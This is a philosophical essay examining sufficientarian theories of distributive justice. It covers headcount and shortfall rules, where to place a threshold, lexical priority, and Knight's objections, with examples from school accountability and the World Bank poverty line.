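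The last axiom has an unacceptable consequence when we combine it with ordinary judgments about people below the threshold. It seems harmless by itself, since giving someone the best possible life hardly seems to make a distribution worse. Alcantud and colleagues connect the axiom with Frankfurt's remark that what matters is whether people have good lives.

Most of us would say that (60, 50) is better than (0, 90), because the first person gains 60 units and the second loses only 40. If we raise the first person to 200 in both distributions, we get (200, 50) and (200, 90). The axiom implies that (200, 50) is still at least as good as (200, 90), even though the second person loses 40 and the first no longer gains anything to justify that loss.

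A critic should therefore reject absolute individual improvement. The other three axioms are compatible with much better rules, such as leximin or minimising the total amount by which people fall short of 100. People who object to absolute priority for those below the threshold will also want to reject the prioritarian threshold, but they don't need to reject it to justify helping B.

Alcantud and colleagues also derive the rule using a liberal principle of noninterference in place of both monotonicity and absolute individual improvement. Suppose that society prefers one distribution to another, and that one person then becomes better off in both, or worse off in both, while nobody else is affected. Under the principle, society must not reverse its preference in a way that goes against that person. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's harm principle. The noninterference principle fails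 in a similar way. If we prefer (60, 50) to (0, 90), and the first person's levels rise to 150 and 149, the principle rules out preferring (149, 90) to (150, 50), although the first person would lose one unit and the second would gain 40.

*Haves and Have-Nots* (Chambers and Ye, 2023) derives a headcount without assuming a threshold. It ranks distributions of what people consume, such as food and clean water. The ranking must satisfy separability and symmetry, where symmetry means that it doesn't matter who gets which bundle. The paper's new axiom, sufficientarian judgment, applies when everyone consumes the same things. If some change in Alice's consumption would then make society worse off, no change in Bob's would make it better off.

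It follows that there can be only two grades of consumption. Suppose there were three grades (low, middle and high) and everyone started at the middle. Alice drops to low, which makes society worse off. By the sufficientarian judgment, raising Bob to high cannot now improve matters. But by separability, if raising Bob from middle to high is an improvement when Alice is at the middle, it is also an improvement when she is low. So there cannot be a third grade. We can call the remaining two "enough" and "not enough". By symmetry, we then judge a society by how many people have enough.

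Chambers and Ye describe the sufficientarian judgment axiom as strongly egalitarian, because it gives absolute priority to Alice once she has fallen behind. Oddly, the axiom leads to a rule that neglects the worst off, because it doesn't let a gain for Bob make up for any of Alice's loss. They also consider a weaker version, on which a gain for Bob can partly but never fully make up for her loss. In a society of two people, this version leads to leximin instead. Critics who care about the worst off can accept the weaker axiom and reject the stronger one.

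Basili and colleagues give each person a grade of 1 for having enough and 0 for not having enough. They then derive the headcount rule from three requirements: a distribution is at least as good as another if nobody's grade is lower in it; it doesn't matter who has which level; and changing one person's grade from 0 to 1 is always an improvement if the other grades stay the same. The first requirement is the one to reject, because it implies that two distributions are equally good whenever each person has the same grade in both. It would then make no difference whether someone without enough has a level of 1 or 99.

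### Goods that are useless in part

Defenders of the headcount rule can reply that a gain may be worthless if it leaves someone below the threshold. Frankfurt said this about the forty-first unit of medicine. Page similarly compares ignoring the threshold to giving food during a famine to people who cannot survive, when that food could have saved others. He also compares the rule to triage, in which doctors with too many patients try to save as many as they can.

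The reply is right about life-saving doses. Suppose that 100 pills will save a patient's life and that fewer will do nothing. If A has 99 pills and B has one, we should give A the last pill rather than give B 98. But if we measure welfare instead of pills, with death as zero and survival as 100, the choice is between (100, 0) and (0, 0). The rival views would also save A, so this case, like Frankfurt's example of ten people and forty units, doesn't favour the headcount rule over them.

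If the threshold is 100 and everyone who lacks enough is at zero, the total shortfall is 100 times the number of people who lack enough, so maximising the number who have enough is the same as minimising the total shortfall. The two rules disagree only when people can be somewhere between zero and the threshold, and in those cases it is better to be closer to the threshold. For example, B has 98 more units in (99, 99) than in (100, 1), and those units can't be worthless, because the units measure benefit.

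Most of what sufficientarians want people to have comes in degrees. Half the food a person needs is much better than none, and the same is true of schooling, income and relief from pain. Money can be an exception when someone needs a definite sum, such as a bus fare or a month's rent, but even then a smaller sum usually buys something else.

Triage doesn't support the rule in other cases either. Doctors may pass over patients they can't help, but they can help B. They would normally treat B first and make A, who is nearly well, wait. They also wouldn't injure one stable patient to make another healthy, which is roughly what we do if we follow the rule and lower some people from 75 to 50 to bring others to 100.

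Alcantud and colleagues suggest that it isn't so implausible to let one person live decently rather than have everyone live a life hardly worth living. This depends on a low threshold, below which nobody's life is much good. They acknowledge the drawback, which Casal had pointed out. With a low threshold, many people who count as having enough will be quite badly off, and it is harder to be indifferent to inequality among them. Raising the threshold makes that indifference easier to accept, but then many people below it have a lot to gain without reaching it.

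Page also mentions the philosopher David Copp's reply that, in hopeless cases, we should give as many people as possible the best chance of reaching the threshold later. This gives us a reason to raise B to 99 if another unit might become available next year. If B will never get another unit, Copp's reply gives us no reason to do so, even though the 98 units would do B just as much good.

### Minimising shortfalls

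The standard repair is to measure how far each person is below the threshold. For someone at level *w*, the shortfall is 100 − *w* if *w* is below 100, and zero otherwise. We can add up the shortfalls and choose the distribution with the smallest total, or give extra weight to larger ones, for instance by squaring each shortfall before adding.

The table applies these rules to three choices. In the first, we can give one unit to A, who is at 99, or 98 units to B, who is at 1. In the second, we can give ten units to either a person at 90 or a person at 10. The third is Page's case of a population at 75, represented by one person from each half.

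| Choice | Outcome | People with enough | Total shortfall | Total of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit or 98 | (100, 1) | 1 | 99 | 9,801 |
| | (99, 99) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten units for either person | (100, 10) | 1 | 90 | 8,100 |
| | (90, 20) | 0 | 90 | 6,500 |
| Taking 25 units from one person | (50, 100) | 1 | 50 | 2,500 |
| | (75, 75) | 0 | 50 | 1,250 |

The headcount rule ranks the first outcome higher every time. Both shortfall rules get the first choice right, but in the other two the plain total ranks the outcomes equally, and only the squared total gives priority to the worse-off person. Basili and colleagues identify the axiom behind these ties. To derive the plain total, they assume that adding the same shortfalls to two distributions doesn't change how they compare. Shortfalls of (0, 10) and (10, 0) are equally bad, since only the names differ. Adding 80 to the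 second person's shortfall in each gives (0, 90) and (10, 80), which by the axiom must also be equally bad. Anyone who thinks deep deprivation is especially urgent should deny this.

Crisp and Huseby give this kind of priority to people far below the threshold. Crisp holds that benefits below the threshold matter more the worse off the recipients are, the more of them there are and the larger the benefits. Basili and colleagues cite Huseby as a sufficientarian who flatly rejects the headcount as a guide to policy and wants to minimise insufficiency instead.

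The priority can also be too strong. Basili and colleagues describe a rule that compares the largest shortfalls first, then the next largest, and so on. With a threshold of 100, this rule would give one unit to one person at 10 rather than raise a million people from 50 to 100. Adding up squared shortfalls instead favours the million, because the one unit reduces the total by 179 and each of the million gains reduces it by 2,500. Crisp's view can also favour the million, because it takes account of how many people benefit and by how much.

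Shortfall rules answer the inverted priority objection, but they no longer give special weight to getting someone to the threshold. With squared shortfalls, raising a person from 1 to 2 counts for 197, while raising a person from 99 to 100, the step that gives them enough, counts for only 1, less than any earlier step. Below 100, the view is a form of prioritarianism, and the threshold only marks where the priority ends.

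These rules can also leave fewer people with enough. Suppose that ten people are at 90, one is at zero, and we have 50 units to give. Bringing five people to the threshold of 100 would reduce the total of the squared shortfalls by 500. Raising the worst-off person to 50 would reduce it by 7,500 and leave nobody with enough. Helping the worst-off person seems right, but it isn't what we would expect from a view whose aim is that people have enough.

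The repair also requires more information. The headcount rule requires only a yes or no for each person, but to measure shortfalls we need to know how far each person is from having enough and to compare those distances. Basili and colleagues divide each capability into a finite number of levels and count the steps to the nearest threshold. This is workable, but it gives every step equal weight, so one step in health counts as much as one step in education. Someone would have to justify those weights, whereas the number of people who have enough is easy to report.

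### Schools rated by their pass rates

American schools provide evidence of what happens when institutions are judged by how many people reach a threshold. No Child Left Behind, a federal law that Chicago's schools began to apply in 2002, put great weight on how many pupils met a proficiency standard in reading and mathematics. Chicago had introduced its own similar system in 1996.

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied both reforms using a difference-in-difference design, comparing how scores changed after a reform among pupils with different levels of earlier achievement. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the distribution but not among the least advantaged. If the reforms had simply improved teaching, we might expect gains at every level. In the 2007 version of the paper, they also report only mixed evidence of gains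 among the most advantaged.

We would expect this if teachers were trying to raise the number of passes. Helping a pupil who will fail anyway, or one who is certain to pass, doesn't change that number. In a presentation of the study, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press report in which a teacher recalls being told to "cross off the kids who would never pass", along with those who would pass if they took the test the next day. They also cite Jennifer Booher-Jennings's research on how teachers in Texas changed their behaviour.

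Another possible explanation for the scores is that the weakest pupils got more attention but needed more than a school could provide. The pass marks help to test this, because their difficulty varied between grades and years. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of standard determines how teachers divide their time among pupils of different abilities, which would be surprising if the weakest pupils couldn't benefit from more attention. Still, Chicago is only one school district, and schools elsewhere may respond differently.

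The study is about incentives, so it can't refute the headcount rule as a moral principle. Someone who accepts the rule could call the reforms a success if more pupils passed. But she would also have to say that the weakest pupils' lack of progress didn't make the result any worse, and few people who care about schools would agree.

A target based on shortfalls would give teachers a different incentive. Suppose the pass mark is 100, one pupil is at 95 and another is at 40, and a teacher has time to raise one of them by ten marks. Helping the first adds one pass but reduces the total shortfall by only five, because marks above 100 don't count. Helping the second adds no passes but reduces the total shortfall by ten. Under a headcount, moving the pass mark would change which pupils are just below it, but teachers would still have an incentive to concentrate on those pupils.

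## Where the threshold is placed and why

Sufficientarians who think that reaching the threshold matters in itself have to show that moral importance changes sharply at some level, and they need a reason for putting the threshold at that level and not another. A school's pass mark doesn't need this kind of defence, because officials could move it up or down a little without making a moral mistake. Critics doubt that sufficientarians can meet either requirement, and Timmer treats the two doubts separately. The no-threshold objection is that no such level exists. The arbitrariness objection is that, even if one does, we have no good reason to place it anywhere in particular. For example, we might be sure that destitution is morally different from mere disadvantage and still have no idea where one ends and the other begins.

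### From absolute priority to none

Suppose that the threshold is 100, A is at 99 and B is at 150, and we can give either one unit to A or many units to B. If people below the threshold have lexical priority, A should get her unit however much B would have gained. But if A starts at 100, she has no priority, although she is still 50 units worse off than B. Timmer quotes Casal, who finds it strange that people can "suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever", and Arneson, who thinks more generally that a small difference in what matters morally should not make a large difference to what we ought to do.

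Arneson's principle amounts to requiring that the curve showing how much a further unit matters at each level have no jumps. Lexical priority violates this condition, and so does a weighted view on which each unit counts 50 times as much below 100 as above it. Shields's bent curve satisfies it, because a unit counts almost the same just below the threshold as just above it. So does the rule of adding up squared shortfalls, because the weight of a small benefit falls to zero as its recipient approaches 100.

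Benbaji calls sufficientarianism "weak" if the priority of the badly off fades out in this way, and "strong" if people just below the threshold still have significant priority. Arneson's principle doesn't conflict with weak views, even those that accept the negative thesis. But, as with squared shortfalls, people who hold weak views can't say that crossing the threshold is especially important. The more difference a threshold makes for people near it, the more clearly it conflicts with Arneson's principle.

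Arneson's principle concerns the things that matter morally, so a counterexample would have to be a small change in welfare that makes a large moral difference. Goods that come in steps don't provide one. One more pound can buy the bus ticket, and Knight's hundredth pill ends the pain, but that pill is a small change only in the number of pills, not in how much somebody suffers.

Benbaji's most developed candidate for a threshold is the loss of personhood. The mental capacities that make someone a person come in degrees, but he thinks being a person is all or nothing, so a slight decline could end someone's personhood. Suppose X and Y both have bad lives, and personhood ends below 100. (Benbaji uses negative numbers, but the distances are the same.) Without treatment, X will fall from just above 100 to 99 and cease to be a person. The resources needed to treat X could instead raise Y from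 105 to 110. Benbaji thinks most of us would find it more urgent to help X, although Y would gain more, and that this greater urgency would disappear if X's personhood were secure.

The example depends on counting the loss of personhood as a loss of about one unit. But Benbaji also says that this loss makes a life no longer worth living, and that people would regard a brain injury that left someone with the mind of a contented infant as a great misfortune. If it is a great misfortune for X, it should presumably count for far more than one unit, and then a utilitarian would help X too. Benbaji answers that the numbers are misleading here, since "one unit lower" doesn't convey what it is to stop being a person. That may well be true, but if the numbers leave out most of what X loses, the example doesn't show that a *small* loss of welfare can matter a great deal.

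Benbaji also appeals to pain. Here 100 stands for a moment that is neither good nor bad for the person having it. A pill could spare X some pain, raising the moment from 99 to 100, or give Y great pleasure, raising it from 100 to 110. Benbaji would give the pill to X. He thinks Z would have no such claim to it if it would raise Z's moment from 100 to 101. Most people will agree with him about X if they imagine a nasty pain. But if X has a faint itch and Y would have the best moment of her week, the pill should probably go to Y. Our reactions seem to depend on how bad the pain is, as we would expect on Arneson's principle.

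Timmer replies that the objection applies to many views without thresholds. On Rawls's theory, a government may have to protect some people's basic liberties at the expense of other people's opportunities. Anyone whose liberties are already secure then has no priority, and may even lose out. Timmer concludes that people "plummet" on any theory that puts some benefits ahead of others. He thinks the few theories that avoid this either recognise a single kind of good or refuse to compare different kinds.

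He is right that lexical priority causes the same trouble in Rawls, but critics have objected to it there too. More theories avoid this trouble than he allows. For example, a theory could measure each person's liberty and income separately, take the square root of each, and add up the results. This theory compares two kinds of good and settles every conflict between them, but there is no sudden drop, because the weight of each good falls gradually as people get more of it.

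### Too low or too high

Even if there is a threshold, it is hard to find a height at which both halves of Frankfurt's doctrine are plausible. Nielsen describes this as a dilemma. If the threshold is low, say at meeting basic needs, it is clearly urgent that people reach it. But someone whose needs are only just met counts as having enough, so the gap between her and the super-rich is of no concern. If the threshold is high, say at contentment, it is easier to believe that inequality above it doesn't matter. But then people who are not quite content count as deprived, just as starving people do. In *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, Axelsen and Nielsen credit the point to Casal.

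Sufficientarians can reduce the problems with either a high or a low threshold. With a high threshold, they can give extra weight to large shortfalls, so that the starving come well before the slightly discontented. With a low threshold, they can follow Shields and let inequality above it matter, though less. But anyone who thinks sufficiency is the whole of distributive justice must reject Shields's solution, because it gives up the negative thesis. Defenders of Frankfurt's doctrine therefore have good reason to prefer a high threshold, and they need to explain what makes that level special.

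### Candidates for the threshold

Arneson doubts that anyone can explain why the threshold belongs at one level rather than another. He argues that possible levels of a flourishing life form a smooth continuum, so a sufficientarian who picks any level faces the question "Why here and not higher or lower?", in a passage that Benbaji quotes. He made a similar complaint about Arthur Ripstein's proposal that everyone should have the resources for "meaningful agency". Arneson said that agency comes in degrees and that no single degree of it gives rise to demands of justice.

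Part of this challenge is easy to meet, because "enough" can be vague and still mark a real difference. As Timmer points out, the lack of an exact moment when day becomes night doesn't make them the same. But sufficientarians often want the strength of people's claims to change sharply at a threshold they admit is blurred. It would be odd to give someone just below the threshold absolute priority over someone just above it when their situations barely differ.

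Cato (2024), in *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability*, tries to build the vagueness into the theory. He treats every level within an interval as a possible threshold, and ranks one distribution above another only if it has fewer people below the threshold for every threshold in the interval. Suppose the interval runs from 90 to 110. Then neither (112, 50) nor (95, 95) is better. The first always has one person below the threshold, while the second has nobody below it if the threshold is 95 or lower and two people below it if the threshold is higher. This is an honest way to treat a vague word, and it removes the need to choose an exact figure, but somebody still has to choose the interval's endpoints. Because Cato's ranking depends only on how many people are below the threshold, it also places (111, 1) above (89, 89), which is hard to accept for the same reasons as before.

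A harder question is what the threshold stands for. *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* (2014) sets aside the difficulty of drawing the line and focuses on the value underlying it. If sufficientarians could identify that value, we might forgive some imprecision about the level. Huseby proposes contentment, Crisp the point at which compassion ends, Nussbaum a set of central capabilities, Axelsen and Nielsen freedom from duress, and Nicole Hassoun a minimally good life.

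| Threshold | What fixes it | Where it falls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | Satisfaction with one's life overall, for good reasons | High, but different for each person | People who are used to deprivation, or miserable without luxuries |
| End of compassion | The point at which a life is good enough that an impartial spectator feels only benevolence | Very high | A contented dog comes before people in pain |
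| Central capabilities | What a life with human dignity requires | Above survival, with a level for each capability | People who can never reach the level |
| Freedom from duress | The absence of pressure that would hold back any normal person | Well above basic needs | Dependent people who face no obstacles but get too little support |
| Minimally good life | The least that a reasonable and caring person would accept | Between survival and flourishing | Reasonable people who disagree about that minimum |

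Huseby's idea of contentment is similar to Frankfurt's, except that the person must be content for good reasons, which excludes someone whose contentment results from manipulation. Davies (2023), in *What Do ‘Humans’ Need?*, considers contentment a morally significant achievement, so a small improvement in someone's circumstances can make an important difference if it makes them content. But he notices that some people are content because they simply don't want more, and others because trying to get more would be too risky or expensive. In the second case, a government might be able to reduce the risk or expense, and the person's contentment is hardly an excuse for not doing so.

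Another difficulty is that contentment can come from any source. In *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, Axelsen and Nielsen imagine two societies with equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has good enough health, education, social relations and political freedom. In Squandaria, many people lack some of these, but they have wonderful opportunities for counting blades of grass, which fully make up for the lost welfare. Axelsen and Nielsen think Succeedia is clearly better, and that theories based on contentment can't explain why. Huseby could say that grass-counting isn't a good reason to be content with bad health. That seems right, but then the threshold depends mostly on which reasons count as good, and he would have to say which ones do.

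Crisp places his threshold higher than most. He rejects setting it where people's needs are met because, in a society of very wealthy people, compassion would favour some transfers to a very poor group, even if they had everything they could be said to need. He suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being, and plausibly more than enough. Few sufficientarians give even a rough figure. But his is an intuition about a good life, and the theory of compassion does little to support it, since Crisp says only that compassion is appropriate until a being's life is sufficiently good.

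Crisp's example of the dog shows another implication of using a single level for all beings. With his figures multiplied by 20 to put the threshold at 100, a thousand people in considerable pain are at 120 and a contented dog is at 60. We can either relieve the people's pain, raising each of them to 400, or give the dog better biscuits for life, raising it to 80. Only the dog is below the threshold, so it has priority. Crisp is prepared to take this conclusion seriously, since an impartial spectator shouldn't favour her own species. Most people will think it shows a mistake in the view. The conclusion results partly from lexical priority and partly from the currency, which is a being's total welfare over its life. By that measure no dog will ever have enough, however well we treat it.

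Nussbaum avoids this by asking what a dignified human life requires. *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* explains that she thinks people should be able to live in a truly human way, which takes more than survival. Eating just enough to stay alive, which might suffice for an animal, isn't a human way to enjoy food. This makes the purpose of her threshold clear, but not how high it should be. Nussbaum says we have to think about each capability in detail to find out how far having enough of it requires having an equal amount. Sen is unwilling even to fix a list of capabilities, because he thinks people should decide by public discussion which ones matter.

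Axelsen and Nielsen borrow the word "duress" from criminal law, where it can excuse people who acted under severe pressure. They think their threshold escapes the dilemma of height because significant pressure in a central area of life is serious enough to be urgent, while the threshold is far enough above basic needs that inequalities beyond it are easier to accept. They divide central capabilities into those we need as living creatures, as agents and as members of society, and argue that "enough" works differently in each group, as their example about votes illustrates.

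This is probably the most promising of the high thresholds, because it explains both why people below it have a complaint and why the complaint might end. But it depends on which pressure counts as "significant". Pressure comes in degrees, so Arneson could ask why this much counts and slightly less doesn't. Davies suggests that an obstacle we can only just manage is descriptively close to one that just overwhelms us, but very different in significance. That difference is real, but as with the hundredth pill, we can explain it without a threshold that matters in itself. The slightly larger obstacle matters much more because it makes someone fail, and failing is a large loss.

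### People who can't reach the threshold

Davies's main objection is to thresholds that are supposed to be the same for everyone. Many theories require people to be able to plan their own lives. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to do this, whatever help they get, although many of them are happy and have loving relationships. A theory that makes autonomy part of having enough implies that they can't live well, and this could do harm if a hospital relied on it to decide whom to treat. (Davies is careful to say that many people with cognitive disabilities do make plans and value their independence.)

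Sufficientarians can say that we should bring people who can't reach the threshold as close to it as possible. Davies replies that this undermines the original reason for choosing autonomy. Autonomy was supposed to avoid arbitrariness because a small increase makes an enormous difference at the point where someone becomes able to direct her own life. That doesn't explain why getting closer to that point without ever reaching it would be good. More autonomy might not even benefit some of these people, whose lives we could improve in other ways. Freedom from duress has a related problem, since a highly dependent person may face no obstacles in Axelsen and Nielsen's sense and still live badly for lack of support.

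Contentment doesn't solve this by itself. If it requires approving of one's life as a whole, some people can never be content. If it requires only not wishing for more, some unhappy people will count as content because they can't form such a wish. Davies therefore adds a simpler kind of contentment, the relaxed and pleasant feeling of having no immediate worries, and takes feeling it regularly as a sign that a life is going well.

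Davies thinks autonomy can be part of having enough for people who are capable of it without being part of it for everyone. Hassoun's account leaves room for this because, as Davies reports, it treats autonomy as necessary for "most" people. This view is more humane than a universal standard, but it means we can no longer answer Arneson by saying that the threshold is where it is because all human beings need the same things.

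### Adding more thresholds

Davies observes that sufficientarians want a threshold to mark both the point below which people's claims are especially urgent and the point above which their claims weaken or end. Separating these functions suggests a solution to the dilemma over how high to set the threshold, which is to use a low threshold for urgency and a high one for the end of special concern. Huseby sets the upper threshold at contentment and the lower one at subsistence or, in later work, at the satisfaction of basic needs.

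Davies would put the lower threshold where life becomes tolerable. He borrows the idea from medical ethics, where people ask whether treatment would impose an intolerable burden on a critically ill infant. People below this threshold may still be able to go on, but their suffering crushes them, so that they lose their enthusiasm for life or give up activities they used to value. If someone puts up with the sluggishness that strong painkillers cause, for instance, that is evidence of how bad the pain is.

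But some people may find life intolerable without several foreign holidays a year. Davies answers that helping them would often mean helping fewer people overall, that people who could more easily change their preferences have weaker claims, and that we can demand better evidence from someone who seems to have everything he needs. These replies are sensible, but they also show that a report of how life feels can't settle who has the stronger claim, since we need further principles to decide which reports should count.

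Benbaji has three thresholds. Two are personhood and pain, which he connects with poverty. The third is luxury, above which any small benefit would be something like another vacation or an even better wine. A benefit of a given size matters more when the person who gets it has more thresholds above them. Among people between the same two neighbouring thresholds, nobody has priority over anybody else, however much better off some are than others. None of the thresholds has absolute priority, because Benbaji thinks the size of a benefit always matters.

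This deals well with some of the objections to a single threshold. A person who lives moderately well can have priority over someone in heavenly bliss, because the luxury threshold lies between them, and we need not treat the first person as destitute. But Arneson's principle now applies in three places. Suppose the thresholds are at 50, 100 and 400. A person at 51 has no priority over a person at 99, who is 48 units better off, but the person at 99 has priority over a person at 101. Benbaji accepts that small differences can matter where larger ones don't, so his defence depends on whether personhood, pain and luxury really are boundaries of this kind. The luxury threshold seems the least secure, because there is a long stretch of comfort between what people would usually call a necessity and what they would usually call a luxury.

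*Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that sufficientarians also have good reasons to accept an upper limit on what anyone may have. The main problem with a low threshold is the gap it allows between people who barely have enough and the super-rich. An upper limit would reduce that gap, but sufficientarians would then have to justify where they set the limit as well as the threshold.

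Adding thresholds therefore answers the dilemma of height but not the arbitrariness objection. If we kept adding them until each drop in priority was tiny, Arneson's principle would pose little problem, but we would have something like Arrhenius's many small shifts, and no individual threshold would matter much. Extra thresholds also don't help with lexical priority if each one carries it. Widerquist (2010) argues in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* that such priority could absorb all our discretionary spending.

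### A threshold we choose

Timmer thinks the search for a special level is a mistake. He finds two kinds of sufficientarianism in Frankfurt's definition of enough, which mentions both contentment and reasonable contentment. One kind uses a "natural" threshold, a fact we could discover, such as the amount of money that makes people content or the number of calories they need. The other uses a "political" threshold, which depends on what people can reasonably expect of each other. Rawls's followers regard the priority of basic liberties as part of the most plausible conception of justice, rather than as a law of nature. Timmer says sufficientarians can regard a threshold in the same way, and that critics would then have to offer a better conception of justice without one.

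He has a similar answer to the arbitrariness objection. If someone asks why the threshold is 100 and not 99, we can say that citizens settled on 100 by a fair democratic procedure and may challenge it later. The exact figure is arbitrary, but not objectionably so. In doubtful cases, officials can treat a person as not having enough unless somebody shows otherwise.

This is a good defence of having thresholds in law and policy, but the comparison with Rawls is less helpful than it looks. Rawls ranks liberties above income, and can defend that ranking by comparing the two kinds of good. A sufficientarian ranks some amounts of a good above other amounts of the *same* good, so she has to say where the higher-ranking amounts stop. Timmer's appeal to procedure gives her a way to choose that level, but no reason to think that benefits on either side of it differ greatly in importance.

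It is also doubtful that a threshold chosen in this way matters in itself, which Timmer's own definition of sufficientarianism requires. A country sets its voting age at 18 because it needs a clear rule and 18 is a reasonable age to choose, not because people's judgment changes on that birthday. If citizens choose a threshold of 100 for the same sort of reason, the threshold is instrumental, and utilitarians and prioritarians can vote for it too.

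Timmer could reply that the procedure only makes precise something that already matters in itself, such as freedom from deprivation, which is a demand we can meet completely. On this interpretation, citizens decide how to apply a threshold that is already important, much as a legislature might specify what counts as a fair trial. This is the best version of his view, and it preserves some non-instrumental weight. But that weight belongs to freedom from deprivation, which people approach gradually, rather than to the figure of 100. It gives us no reason to treat someone at 99 very differently from someone at 101, apart from the convenience of having a rule. Timmer could therefore say that ending deprivation is especially important, but he couldn't use the vote to show that nothing matters above the line.

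### The World Bank's poverty line

The best-known threshold in practice is the World Bank's international poverty line, which marks extreme poverty. The Bank sets it at the median of low-income countries' national poverty lines, converted into dollars at rates that reflect what money buys in each country, rather than deriving it from a theory of what people need. Many of the national lines start from the cost of a diet with enough calories and add an allowance for other necessities, so the international line depends partly on how many calories people need and partly on the decisions of many governments.

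In June 2025 the World Bank raised its international poverty line from $2.15 a day per person, in 2017 prices, to $3.00 in 2021 prices. Inflation explains only part of the increase. Surveys in many poorer countries had begun to record household consumption more fully, and governments had raised their national lines to match. The Bank's estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, or from 9 to 10.5 percent of the world's population. The new line alone would have added more than 125 million people, but the Bank also included new survey data, notably from India, that lowered the count.

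The revision fits Timmer's idea of a political threshold quite well. The Bank had reasons for its method, it applied the method openly, and critics can propose another. But the new line made nobody poorer. Somebody living on $2.90 a day, in 2021 prices, was above the old line and is below the new one, with the same food and the same house. If raising people above the line had lexical priority, she would have gone from no priority to absolute priority because of a change in other countries' statistics. It makes more sense to say that she was badly off all along and the Bank has changed how it counts people like her.

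The claim that everyone above $3.00 a day has enough would also be implausible. The Bank also reports how many people live on less than $4.20 and $8.30 a day, its lines for lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. A government can use all three lines to track poverty without believing that a person's claim to help changes sharply at any of them.

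## Absolute priority for people below the threshold

Many sufficientarians think that people below the threshold have absolute priority over everyone else. Crisp and Huseby say this explicitly, and Martha Nussbaum holds that justice requires every citizen to have a basic level of capability. Knight objects that this view, lexical sufficientarianism, sacrifices too much of everything else for small gains below the threshold.

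The excessiveness objection still applies if sufficientarians drop the negative thesis. A lexical sufficientarian can answer the indifference objection by caring about equality or priority among people who have enough, and the inverted priority objection by aiming to bring people as close to the threshold as possible. But she turns to equality or priority only once everyone is as close to having enough as possible. She may never reach that point, because doctors may always be able to do a little more for one person with a rare disease.

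### Knight's four cases

Each of Knight's examples is a choice between leaving someone at 99 and making sure that everyone has at least 100.

| What the case tests | Someone lacks enough | Everyone has enough |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benefits | A 200, B 99 | A 100, B 100 |
| Number of people | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | Eleven people at 100 |
| Distribution above the threshold | A 200, B 200, C 99 | A 300, B 100, C 100 |
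| Responsibility and desert | Saints 200, sinners 99 | Saints 100, sinners 200 |

A lexical sufficientarian has to choose the right-hand outcome every time. In the case about the size of benefits, A loses 100 units so that B can gain one. Knight points out that she can't defend (100, 100) on the ground that it is equal, because she ignores equality while it is still possible to bring someone closer to the threshold. She has to justify the whole of A's loss by B's one unit. Such cases become more common if we measure capabilities instead of welfare, since a slight shortfall in any of Nussbaum's ten capabilities would justify denying a benefit of any size to people who have enough.

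In the case about numbers, ten people each lose 100 units so that one person, B, can have one more. The verdict would be the same if the ten were billions. But each of them loses so much that even someone who refuses to add up different people's losses could object. We can isolate the effect of numbers by starting the ten at 101 instead of 200, so that each loses only one unit. With ten people, the trade may seem acceptable, because B is worse off than any of them. With a billion, it is hard to see how B's one unit could outweigh all the losses, even if it counts for somewhat more than each of them.

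The totals in (200, 200, 99) and (300, 100, 100) are 499 and 500, so the choice between them isn't about waste. The second outcome gives C one more unit and moves 100 from B to A, who already had plenty. A and B have enough either way, but they are equal in the first outcome, and A has three times as much as B in the second. A lexical sufficientarian may think this gap very unfair, but must still choose the second outcome because C is below the threshold in the first. Knight considers this more troubling than the indifference objection. Sufficientarians can answer that objection by adding a principle for people above the threshold, but the lexical sufficientarian already has such a principle, and it makes no difference here.

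The objection also applies when someone will fall below the threshold whichever outcome is chosen. Knight also compares (200, 200, 98) with (300, 99, 99), where the threshold is 100 and the total shortfall is two units in both outcomes. If deeper shortfalls matter more, it is better to have two people at 99 than one at 98, so a lexical sufficientarian again has to choose the more unequal outcome, (300, 99, 99).

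Nielsen noticed that an earlier version of this argument fits badly with the objection about the size of benefits. If we reject (300, 100, 100) because we value equality, we also have some reason to prefer (100, 100) to (200, 99). Knight answers that prioritarian reasons fit both cases better. If we add up the square roots of the numbers in each distribution, (200, 200, 99) scores 38.23 and (300, 100, 100) scores 37.32, so a prioritarian can reject the lexical verdict in both cases. A utilitarian, however, would choose (300, 100, 100) for its slightly higher total, and so would someone who looks only at the worst off. The three-person case will therefore persuade only people who already care how benefits above the threshold are shared.

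### Saints and sinners

In Knight's example, half the population are saints, who work tirelessly in rewarding and socially useful jobs. The other half are sinners, who have the same abilities but lounge around or even burn down their own houses. Knight supposes that the saints deserve 200 units each and the sinners 90. If the sinners get 99, they have slightly more than they deserve. If everyone has enough, the saints get half of what they deserve and the sinners get more than twice as much as they deserve.

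This example is less specific to sufficiency than the other three. If we ignore desert, half the population has 200 in both outcomes, and the other half has 99 in one and 100 in the other. Utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians would all choose the outcome with 100, so the case counts against any view that ignores desert. It is especially difficult for lexical sufficientarians because they can add desert only as a tiebreaker, while prioritarians can give it as much weight as they like.

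Huseby thinks that responsibility matters only when two people are equally badly off. He imagines two people in need, one of whom is worse off through his own fault, and would help that person first. Knight might agree. If the two are at 20 and 21 and deserve exactly that, it would be reasonable to give a spare unit to either. But the more deserving person misses out on very little if the other gets the unit, whereas the saints lose half of what they deserve if the sinners are brought up to the threshold.

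Casal suggests a compromise with luck egalitarianism, the view that people should be equally well off except where the differences result from their own choices. Under her compromise, people's choices could make them worse off than others but never leave them without enough. Knight replies that this still requires giving the sinners 200 and the saints 100. If responsibility takes priority instead, so that only people who aren't at fault have a claim to enough, we protect the saints but abandon anyone who has made a serious mistake. Knight would rather weigh sufficiency and responsibility against each other.

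A government would struggle to avoid the conflict by preventing ruinous choices, because people make them despite strong disincentives. To stop people from refusing to work, for example, it might have to restrict their liberty or threaten to withdraw their benefits, which sufficientarians would particularly dislike. A reviewer of Knight's article offered a political defence instead, arguing that politicians already talk so much about responsibility that they neglect the poor, and that philosophers shouldn't encourage them. That may be a good reason for tact, but it doesn't show what justice requires.

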